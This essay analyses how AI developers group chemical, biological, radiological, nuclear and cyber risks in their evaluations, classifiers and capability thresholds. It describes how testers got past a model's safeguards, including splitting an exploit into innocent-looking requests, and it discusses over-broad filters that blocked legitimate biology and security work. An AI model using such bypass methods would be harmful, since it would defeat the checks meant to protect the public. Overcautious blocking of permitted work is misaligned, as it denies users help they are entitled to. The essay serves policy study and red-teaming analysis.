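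The critics said little about radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of the harm such weapons could do. An abandoned radiotherapy source killed four people, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000 others for contamination.

The law also treats these weapons differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both ban possession, but the first provides for inspections and the second has no system for checking compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on radiological weapons in 1979, but none followed. The main nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while other members agree not to acquire any. Panofsky called some uses of nuclear weapons legal. *The 1996 ICJ Opinion and the Legality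 of Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a letter, objected that the International Court of Justice had found their use or threatened use generally illegal, with a possible exception when a state's survival was at stake.

Panofsky and Enemark rank nuclear weapons first because they asked which weapon causes the most destruction. AI developers ask where information from a model would add the most risk, so they tend to rank biological risks first. A lone individual with perfect instructions would still have no fissile material, while someone with ordinary laboratory access may mainly lack experience. Both rankings can be right because they answer different questions, and which risk a shared label obscures depends on the question being asked.

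### What a single CBRN result can hide

A single CBRN score can hide a change in a model's performance on one weapon type, much as a pooled self-harm score can hide failures on eating disorders. If 50 of a test's 1,000 questions concern radiological weapons, a model that goes from 20 to 80 per cent correct on those questions, while its other results stay the same, gains only 3 percentage points overall.

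Research can narrow to biology in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of AI risk using seven attributes, then traces how each could lead to harm. It gives CBRN a single profile, in which the harm is intentional, comes from a capable model rather than a faulty one, starts with humans, involves a single agent, follows a linear path, is a direct effect, and has "internalized" reach. The path it traces for CBRN is purely biological, from a biological design tool to the release of a biological agent.

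The attributes "internalized" and "linear" fit a contagious disease poorly. Chin defines internalized reach as consequences that mostly stay with those directly involved in the activity, but a contagious disease harms people far outside that group. Chin also associates feedback loops with non-linear risks, and an epidemic has such a loop because each infected person can infect others. Both attributes fit a local chemical release somewhat better, though most victims of a chemical attack have no part in carrying it out.

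The profile for cyber offence differs from the one for CBRN only in that either humans or AI systems may start the attack. So the seven attributes are evidently too coarse to separate the four weapon types, which differ mainly in materials, contagion and scale. Chin does call biology a "subset" of CBRN, and proposes using the attributes to find broad protections and the paths to find specific ones. Checking customers' identities might help with all four weapons, but restricting biological design tools would do nothing about a radiological attack.

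Amazon has tested the four risks separately. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured uplift, the help a model gives a malicious actor beyond what other sources offer. They recruited 527 people with limited training to write attack plans for invented scenarios. One group used only public tools such as internet search, another used a pre-release model from the start, and another wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

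The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, equal at least 10 per cent of the rating scale, and appear both when people created plans and when they revised them. The results differed sharply by weapon type.

| | Material uplift? | Model-assisted work rated expert-level (%) | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon (%) |
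|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69 | 11 |
| Biological | No | 19 | 7 |
| Radiological | Yes | 68 | 23 |
| Nuclear | No | 26 | 8 |

Pooling the expert-level ratings, weighted by the number of plans, would give about 44 per cent, which does not describe any of the four risks. A developer who tested only biology would have found the lowest rating and no uplift, and might have released the model without noticing the radiological problem. Amazon instead addressed that problem by adding training examples and changing its moderation system. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

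Earlier controlled studies of uplift were mostly about biology. The arms-control critics barely discussed radiological weapons, and Chin traces no path for them. This model helped most with radiological weapons, the part of the group that had received the least attention.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each domain independently. Their results support this, though the table may make the gaps between domains look more exact than they are. Different technical experts rated different weapons, so a stricter panel of biologists could account for some of the low biological ratings. Each group had only about 45 people per weapon type, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The participants were novices, so the study provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained scientist. The experts could only estimate whether a plan would work, because testing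 one would be unethical.

The nuclear result is especially easy to misread. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios planned as a lone attacker with $7,500, while those in the nuclear scenario planned as a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border. They didn't plan to build a bomb, and the experts didn't estimate casualties. "No material uplift" in the nuclear row means the model didn't measurably help participants plan the smuggling. If a summary reported only that "three of the four CBRN areas showed no uplift", many readers would take it as reassurance about nuclear weapons.

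Developers may still be right to put biology first despite the biological result. Uplift measures how much a model helps, but expected harm also depends on how bad a successful attack would be. A little help causing a pandemic could matter more than a lot of help with a local attack.

### How developers divide the group now

OpenAI split the group in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Biological and chemical capabilities remain together in one category, and the company measures them for every major release. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are in a separate "research category", for areas that don't yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an otherwise critical commentary, accepted this change on the grounds that biology is by far the biggest of the four threats.

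OpenAI still used this division in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models "High" in biological and chemical risk, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* applies the same combined category to newer versions of two of them.

According to a footnote in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because biological threats are potentially more severe. This works well if dangerous ability appears first in biology, since the resulting safeguards then cover chemistry early, but a biology test will miss dangerous ability that appears first in chemistry. In Amazon's study, experts gave the top ratings to chemical work more than three times as often as to biological work. The model was not OpenAI's, and neither field showed material uplift, but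 the gap is large enough that OpenAI should check whether its indicator works.

OpenAI has put the four back together for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, has one CBRN heading with three tiers of risk. The lowest tier is general, the middle one concerns help with creating known biological or chemical threats, and the highest concerns new threats comparable to the most dangerous biological agents, or a model that can make a biological threat without human help. No tier describes a nuclear or radiological capability. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that it is still working out how to assess those risks, but someone who saw only "CBRN, Tier 2" could easily assume that it had assessed all four. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its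 approach.

The two documents also define severe harm differently, which affects what belongs in the group. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document counts any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A radiological attack that killed 60 people and closed a city centre for years would meet the lower standard but might not meet the higher one. A company that takes the lower standard seriously therefore has more reason to test for radiological uplift.

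Other developers have grouped these risks differently. In 2025 Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies set thresholds for CBRN as a group, while Meta's covered only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, covered only biology, so it had moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Anthropic's own tests in 2025 concentrated on biology, and it relied on a partnership with the American government's nuclear security agency for nuclear and radiological risks. Companies revise these policies often, so the groupings may have changed since 2025. Gupta and colleagues observe that the major frameworks all tie decisions to thresholds, but that companies define and test those thresholds in substantially different ways.

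### What the four have in common

The same people may seek more than one of these weapons. Before its nerve-agent attack, Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to spread anthrax. A team responsible for all four risks could keep following such a group when it changed plans, whereas a team that watched only for biological misuse might lose track of it. In Amazon's study, the researchers used the same invented attacker for the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios. They wrote a different character for the nuclear scenario because they judged that the first one's ideology didn't fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Shared actors are therefore a better argument for grouping chemical, biological and radiological risks than for including nuclear risks with them.

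Much of the expertise overlaps too. Amazon's 32 specialists in terrorism, crime and security generally rated plans across several weapon types, because questions about avoiding the police are similar whatever the weapon. The radiological and nuclear technical experts were largely the same people. Few people have this knowledge, so if a company or government set up four separate teams, they would compete for the same experts. But chemists and biologists needed their own panels, so the overlap supports a shared security team more than a shared technical test.

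It is less clear whether emergency response should group these threats together. Many armed forces have a single specialist unit for all of them, and in the first minutes after an attack nobody may know which kind it was. Enemark argues that such units are useful mainly after a chemical attack, when they can detect the substance, decontaminate the area and treat casualties. They might be able to disarm a nuclear device but could do little about the effects of an explosion. In an unannounced biological attack, the first people to respond would probably be doctors and nurses who noticed unusual illnesses. A shared unit can still be worth having for its equipment and training, as long as hospitals don't rely on it to handle a biological attack.

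Enemark also considers the moral argument that these weapons belong together because they are inherently indiscriminate, whereas an army can at least aim conventional bombs at soldiers. If experts say that chemical weapons aren't weapons of mass destruction, using them might come to seem more acceptable. Enemark replies that poisoning or infecting people is abhorrent because of the manner of death, not the number of deaths, so nobody needs the label to condemn it. For an AI developer, though, the moral argument does support the simple rule that a model should never knowingly help anyone make any of these weapons, which the developer can follow without ranking them.

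Secrecy is the most practical reason to group these risks. Nuclear weapon design is classified, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A company can't publish a detailed evaluation of nuclear risk, and may not be allowed to write one. If every risk needed its own public evaluation before it could have a safeguard, there might be no safeguard for nuclear risk. Including it in a CBRN policy at least commits the company to protect against it.

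Secrecy makes a combined result more misleading, because readers can't tell whether the nuclear result was reassuring, was kept secret or doesn't exist because nobody ran a test. A developer can solve most of this problem without revealing anything sensitive. It can keep one policy for all four kinds of weapon and state for each whether anyone tested the model, who tested it and what kind of task they used. For nuclear weapons, the entry might say only that a government laboratory ran the test and that the result is classified.

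## What happens when a model blocks all of biology or cybersecurity?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, whether they concerned a dangerous virus or a school exam. The company then narrowed its filters in stages, setting different limits for biology and cybersecurity. The episode shows in some detail what a developer gains and loses by treating a whole field as one safety category.

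### The filter at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only a small group of organisations that protect important software could use Mythos. Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, and about distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival model. When a classifier flagged any of the three, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

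Anthropic had long run a narrow filter for questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted it to be enough. It worried that well-resourced attackers would want help with risky research, and the new model could do more of that research than earlier ones. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

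Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including people whose work had nothing to do with biology. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, one of the company's heads of product, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and said she expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less frequent.

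This argument is better than it may sound to a frustrated biologist. If Anthropic had held Fable back, biologists would have gone on using Opus, so a fallback to Opus left them roughly where they were. A fallback also hurts an innocent user less than a refusal, because a capable model still answers. And when missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic and the system can't sort requests accurately, one broad rule can have the least expected harm, as the earlier break-even calculation showed.

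Anthropic reported early on that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about biology. If 3 per cent of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, 97 per cent of sessions would still have none, even though biologists would never get an answer from Fable.

### Complaints and the company's reply

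pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from researchers when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. Anthropic was promoting the new model's value for drug discovery at the time. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

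Software developers had similar complaints. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* calls this a major criticism among developers. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards overly broad, and offered the complaints as evidence of how strong the safeguards were. But complaints are poor evidence that a filter blocks the right requests, because a filter that blocked everything would draw even more of them.

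The broad filter also made the model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A low score could therefore mean that the model was weak at a task or that a classifier had intervened.

A later release made it possible to measure part of the loss. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one model, on a test of long computing tasks. Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards that intervened on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. If that is right, then even after Anthropic had loosened the safeguards, they stopped Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

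Anthropic replied to the complaints about biology by saying it knew the filter would produce many false positives, and accepted them because misuse of Fable in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". It cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological or chemical weapons programmes, and argued that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

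The argument for blocking a whole field is strongest for biology, where one successful attack could start an epidemic. It is weaker for much of cybersecurity, because refusing a legitimate request there can cause the same kind of harm as allowing a malicious one. If Fable won't help a hospital's engineer find a flaw, the flaw remains for an attacker to exploit. A team that counted only the engineer's lost time would underestimate the harm of a needless refusal and set its threshold for blocking too low.

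### A bypass that gave attackers nothing new

Three days after the launch, the American government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to use the flaw.

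Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass was real, but by Anthropic's account it gave attackers no added capability, because they could get the same help from other models.

Anthropic had intended the classifier to block such requests anyway because of what it calls a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against bypasses, since a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material.

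Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and Fable returned on 1 July. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers were therefore inconvenienced by the fix for a bypass that, on Anthropic's own evidence, had exposed nothing special. That may still have been justified to get the model back. But the episode shows how a broad category can turn a minor event into a serious one, because a breach of the rule looks the same from outside whether or not it reveals anything dangerous.

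### How cyber misuse divides

After Fable returned, Anthropic published the four groups its classifiers sort cybersecurity work into. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand notes that the company responds differently to each group.

Prohibited uses include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for hiding from security software. These help attackers far more than they help defenders. High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign work includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to incidents.

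Small changes in a task can move it from one end of this list to the other. Taking malware apart to see how it works is classed as benign, while debugging it is prohibited, although both may require many of the same skills. Anthropic also concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

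These classifiers don't cover fraud or cryptocurrency theft, though separate systems handle some of that misuse. The AILuminate benchmark, however, groups fraud with hacking, so a "cybercrime" score could cover quite different behaviour depending on who produced it.

The July policy was hard to apply to vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, while letting it find easier ones. This aim makes sense, because a flaw that any model can find gives an attacker little advantage and is worth fixing quickly. But when someone asks a model to check a large program, neither the user nor the classifier can predict how hard its flaws will be to find. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

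### August: letting everyday biology through

On 7 August Anthropic replaced its biology classifier. To make the new one, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it again. The main changes were to the rules and the training data, the two early stages at which pooling risks in one category can erase a distinction.

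The new classifier lets Fable explain symptoms, interpret laboratory results, teach biology and give clinicians more help. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. The effect on a user's total fallbacks depends on the share that biology had caused. The total would fall by 34 per cent in a product where biology caused 40 per cent of fallbacks, but by only 8.5 per cent where it caused 10 per cent, as it might in a tool for programmers.

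Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives two examples of why such work is hard to sort. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request from either project might look alarming without context.

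Professional biologists lose a lot when a model blocks all of biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent typical in the field. Fable's users couldn't get that help because the filter still blocked molecular design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company's most capable model blocked life science research tasks, and calls an access programme for scientists one of the company's highest priorities.

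The three remaining subjects may not need the same rule. Poisons don't spread as a virus can, so failing to block a dangerous toxicology request would usually put fewer people at risk. A developer could reasonably keep a very wide safety margin for work on making viruses more transmissible and a narrower one for questions about how the body breaks down a toxin. However, a classifier might not be able to tell such requests apart reliably.

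### What the 85 per cent leaves out

Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The main text of its announcement gives a figure for the drop in fallbacks but not for the harmful requests the classifier misses.

The fall could have come from a higher decision threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through, or from a classifier that is better at telling requests apart. Anthropic describes both in its announcement, which includes a diagram of the boundary moving towards the harmful side and says the classifier has become better at noticing subtle differences. Working out how much each contributed would require measuring the miss rate before and after the change.

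Suppose the old filter flagged 9,000 of 10,000 biology requests and the new one flags 1,350. If the new filter still catches every harmful request, the change has no downside. If just one of the 7,650 newly permitted requests is harmful, the change is worthwhile only if missing that request does less damage than about 7,650 needless fallbacks. That would be easy to decide for an ordinary harm but hard for a request that might help start an epidemic, and Anthropic's argument about catastrophic harm implies that it should have measured the new filter's misses carefully.

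It may have done so privately. A detailed account of which requests get through would help attackers, which is a good reason not to publish one. A miss rate for each broad group of tests would reveal much less, and it would help outsiders judge whether the August change made Fable more precise or only more permissive.

In August, Anthropic described the 85 per cent as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. By September, it was applying the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measures, though both descriptions could be roughly right if everyday questions had caused nearly all the fallbacks.

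### September: finding a flaw and using it

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and changed the cyber rules. Fable would now look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It would still pass requests to write exploits, do penetration testing or find flaws in compiled programs to an Opus model. Compiled programs, or binaries, are the versions that computers run, and they are much harder for people to read.

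Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains the distinction. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the finished program, so a request to search a binary is more likely to come from an attacker. This rule disadvantages some people who have innocent reasons to search a binary.

The table is a rough summary of who benefits from each task.

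| Task | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Very high | Low | Answers, with some false positives |
| Finding flaws in source code | High | Some | Answers |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Some | High | Fallback |
| Penetration testing, writing exploits | High, with the owner's permission | High | Fallback |
| Writing ransomware | Very low | Very high | Fallback |

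This line is easier to apply than the July one because a classifier can usually detect whether a user has supplied source code. But supplying source code is an imperfect sign of intent. Much of the world's infrastructure uses open-source software, and anyone can download its code, so an attacker can search it for vulnerabilities as easily as its maintainers can.

Anthropic's tests provide a better reason to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. In one test, models looked for flaws in open-source software and tried to build an attack using what they found. In another, they tried to write working exploits for known crashes in Firefox. The company ran Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

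| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a flaw (%) | 79.4 | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| Top scores for taking control of the software | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox trials with a full exploit (%) | 52.4 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

The stronger models were no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws, but they were far better at exploiting them. Opus 5 was already available to everyone and searched source code for flaws, so letting Fable do the same probably added little risk. Letting Fable write exploits would have added a good deal of risk. If Anthropic had tested only "cyber capability" as a whole, it would have missed the reason to treat the two tasks differently.

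The first test, however, provides little evidence about the subtle flaws that only the best human experts find, which were the ones Anthropic had tried to keep out of reach in July. To count as finding a flaw, a model only had to make the software crash in a particular way, and Anthropic had chosen places in the code where crashes were known to be possible.

By September, anyone could ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months earlier, a bypass had made it find vulnerabilities, and its suspension had followed. The model had become more capable since then, but the change was mainly in the company's judgement about which part of cybersecurity was dangerous.

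### What the cyber figures measure

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. It also says that the new safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Many blocks on vulnerability searches were intentional under the old policy, so removing them reduces interventions without correcting any error. Part of the improvement came from changing what counts as an error. That can be a good way to improve a category, but it isn't evidence that the classifier became more accurate.

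Anthropic published more about the harmful requests its classifiers missed in cybersecurity than it had for biology. It says the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cyber examples, meaning they caught essentially all of them. It reports one result for all harmful categories together, but this matters little with a score this high. The number of examples matters more, because a perfect score on 300 of them, for instance, would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1 per cent.

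Outside testers also tried to get past the safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs, another testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone.

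In ten sessions, however, the Trajectory testers made some progress by splitting the attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. They had Fable explain a type of flaw in one request and write a small utility in another, without revealing what the pieces were for. In four of the ten sessions, the testers got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable's help.

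That expectation may be right for old, well-documented flaws, but the method is a problem for anyone who divides a category by task. As the tasks get narrower, more of them look harmless, and an attacker can assemble more from the permitted ones. A filter that blocked everything related to cybersecurity would leave fewer pieces to collect. Narrow rules therefore need another safeguard, such as monitoring a user's whole history for the parts of one attack.

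### Separate doors for separate professions

The hardest requests to sort are those that a professional and a criminal would word identically. Penetration testers ask how to break into systems because that is their job. Anthropic says such work is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with what authorisation. The request doesn't show a classifier either of these, so the company checks the person instead. Trusted access is the general name for programmes that give vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed.

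Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and each relaxes only the safeguards in its own field. A biologist approved to design proteins with Mythos is still subject to the cyber filter, and an approved penetration tester is still subject to the biology filter. This is sensible, because proof that someone tests banks' computers doesn't show that they can be trusted with virology. Someone who needed both kinds of access, such as an engineer who secures the software in a virus laboratory, would have to apply twice.

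Anthropic has divided its cyber programme into smaller categories. The *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October, sets out three levels.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit writing | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
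| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users may still run into refusals, because the company hasn't finished adjusting the safeguards.

Checking people before giving them access means that legitimate users may be wrongly turned away when they apply, instead of having individual requests wrongly blocked. A large company with a security certificate and a known testing team can meet the requirements with little trouble. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a passport and perhaps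 a live photograph, but can't get permission to write exploits, however skilled they are. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand.

Biologists also waited longer for access than cyber defenders did. Selected cyber defenders had used Mythos-class models since April. Anthropic promised biologists a programme at the June launch, was still promising one in August, and had enrolled its first participants by 1 September. For nearly three months, legitimate virologists could not get the capabilities that the filter withheld. If a developer blocks a whole field while it works out how to vet people, a large part of the harm comes from how long they have to wait.

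AI developers can also help defenders without vetting each of them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct conversation with a model, where an attacker can steer it. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns only a description of each flaw with a suggested fix. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. An attacker could still scan someone else's open-source code and learn about its flaws, but would then have to write the exploit without Mythos, and writing exploits was where the Mythos models had their big advantage.

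### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI also vets users for cyber work. Axios reports that the company gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports having enrolled in OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and describes Anthropic's as similar. Both companies have thus concluded that, for some cyber tasks, they can learn more from who the user is than from the request.

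The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. As The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still above the previous model's 33 per cent.

Moonshot had fewer options than Anthropic because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's classifiers, and Moonshot can't check who they are. A gap in the model's knowledge is one of the few safeguards that remain after the weights are published, although a determined user could try to fill the gap with further training.

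The gap was small. The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal. Hacking probably depends largely on general skill at programming and reasoning, so removing the attack material leaves most of the ability in place. The removal also affects defenders and attackers equally. A single hacking score doesn't show whether the model got worse at writing exploits, which would mainly hinder attackers, or at finding flaws, which would hinder the people trying to fix them.

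### Holding back the next model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the two are one model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the two access programmes, which the company had recently expanded.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, facing much the same choice, it had instead released Fable behind an imprecise filter. The pause delays new models for every user, whereas the June filter mainly hindered biologists, chemists and people who work in security.

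## Should capability thresholds be set separately for each risk?

A developer has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need a filter before deciding what the filter should block. Most large developers base the first decision on capability thresholds, which they can set for the model as a whole or separately for each risk.

### How a threshold policy works

Under a threshold policy, a developer names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and applies safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Most of these commitments are voluntary, according to an international scientific review of AI risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

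OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. One of OpenAI's four tests for this has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Its warning line is a score of 31 per cent, which about one in five virologists would beat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, scored 56 per cent. Astra also passed the warning lines on two of the other tests, but on the fourth, about errors in published laboratory methods, it scored 41 per cent against a line of 54.

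OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, which required safeguards against misuse before release and security controls to stop anyone stealing it. OpenAI based this decision partly on the scores, and says that laboratory studies with human participants may yet change it.

The simplest safety policy gives the whole model one level, which determines all its safeguards. A developer can instead set a threshold for each risk but apply the same package of safeguards when any threshold is crossed. Or it can give each threshold its own safeguards, so that a model that is good at hacking gets added protections only against hacking. Anthropic has moved from the first approach towards the third in less than three years.

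### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The term applied both to models and to the safeguards they needed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

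Under Anthropic's original policy, very different abilities could move a model up a safety level. One was the ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the threshold it had originally set, didn't require the ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching that threshold now leads to further testing instead. The old rule could therefore have required expensive safeguards because of an ability that didn't need them.

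The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave each dangerous ability its own threshold and used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards. But the safeguards remained largely shared; *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, summarises the policy as requiring ASL-3 for both help with CBRN weapons and autonomous research.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. It also dropped a promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

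Two months later Anthropic narrowed the shared package so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. To justify this, it needed a different argument for each risk. For weapons, it said the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. For automated research, it said the main danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company. Both arguments may be right, but they don't automatically extend to other risks. If Anthropic had put cyberattacks under the same standard, it would have had to consider whether a foreign government might recruit an employee to steal a model that was good at hacking.

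Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- **Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.
- **New kinds of chemical and biological weapon.** The model can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
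- **Misaligned AI in important settings.** AI systems have enough access, independence and capacity for deception that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe.
- **Automated research.** AI can replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or is making AI progress dramatically faster.

Each threshold has its own planned safeguards, although the plans for the two weapons thresholds overlap heavily. None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or radiological weapons. Fable's classifiers do screen for cyber misuse, however, so the list of thresholds alone gives a poor idea of what Anthropic guards against.

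The 2026 rewrite also loosened the 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't show that the catastrophic risk is contained. Separating the thresholds didn't require this change, since a company could set one threshold per risk and promise unconditionally to pause at each.

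### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

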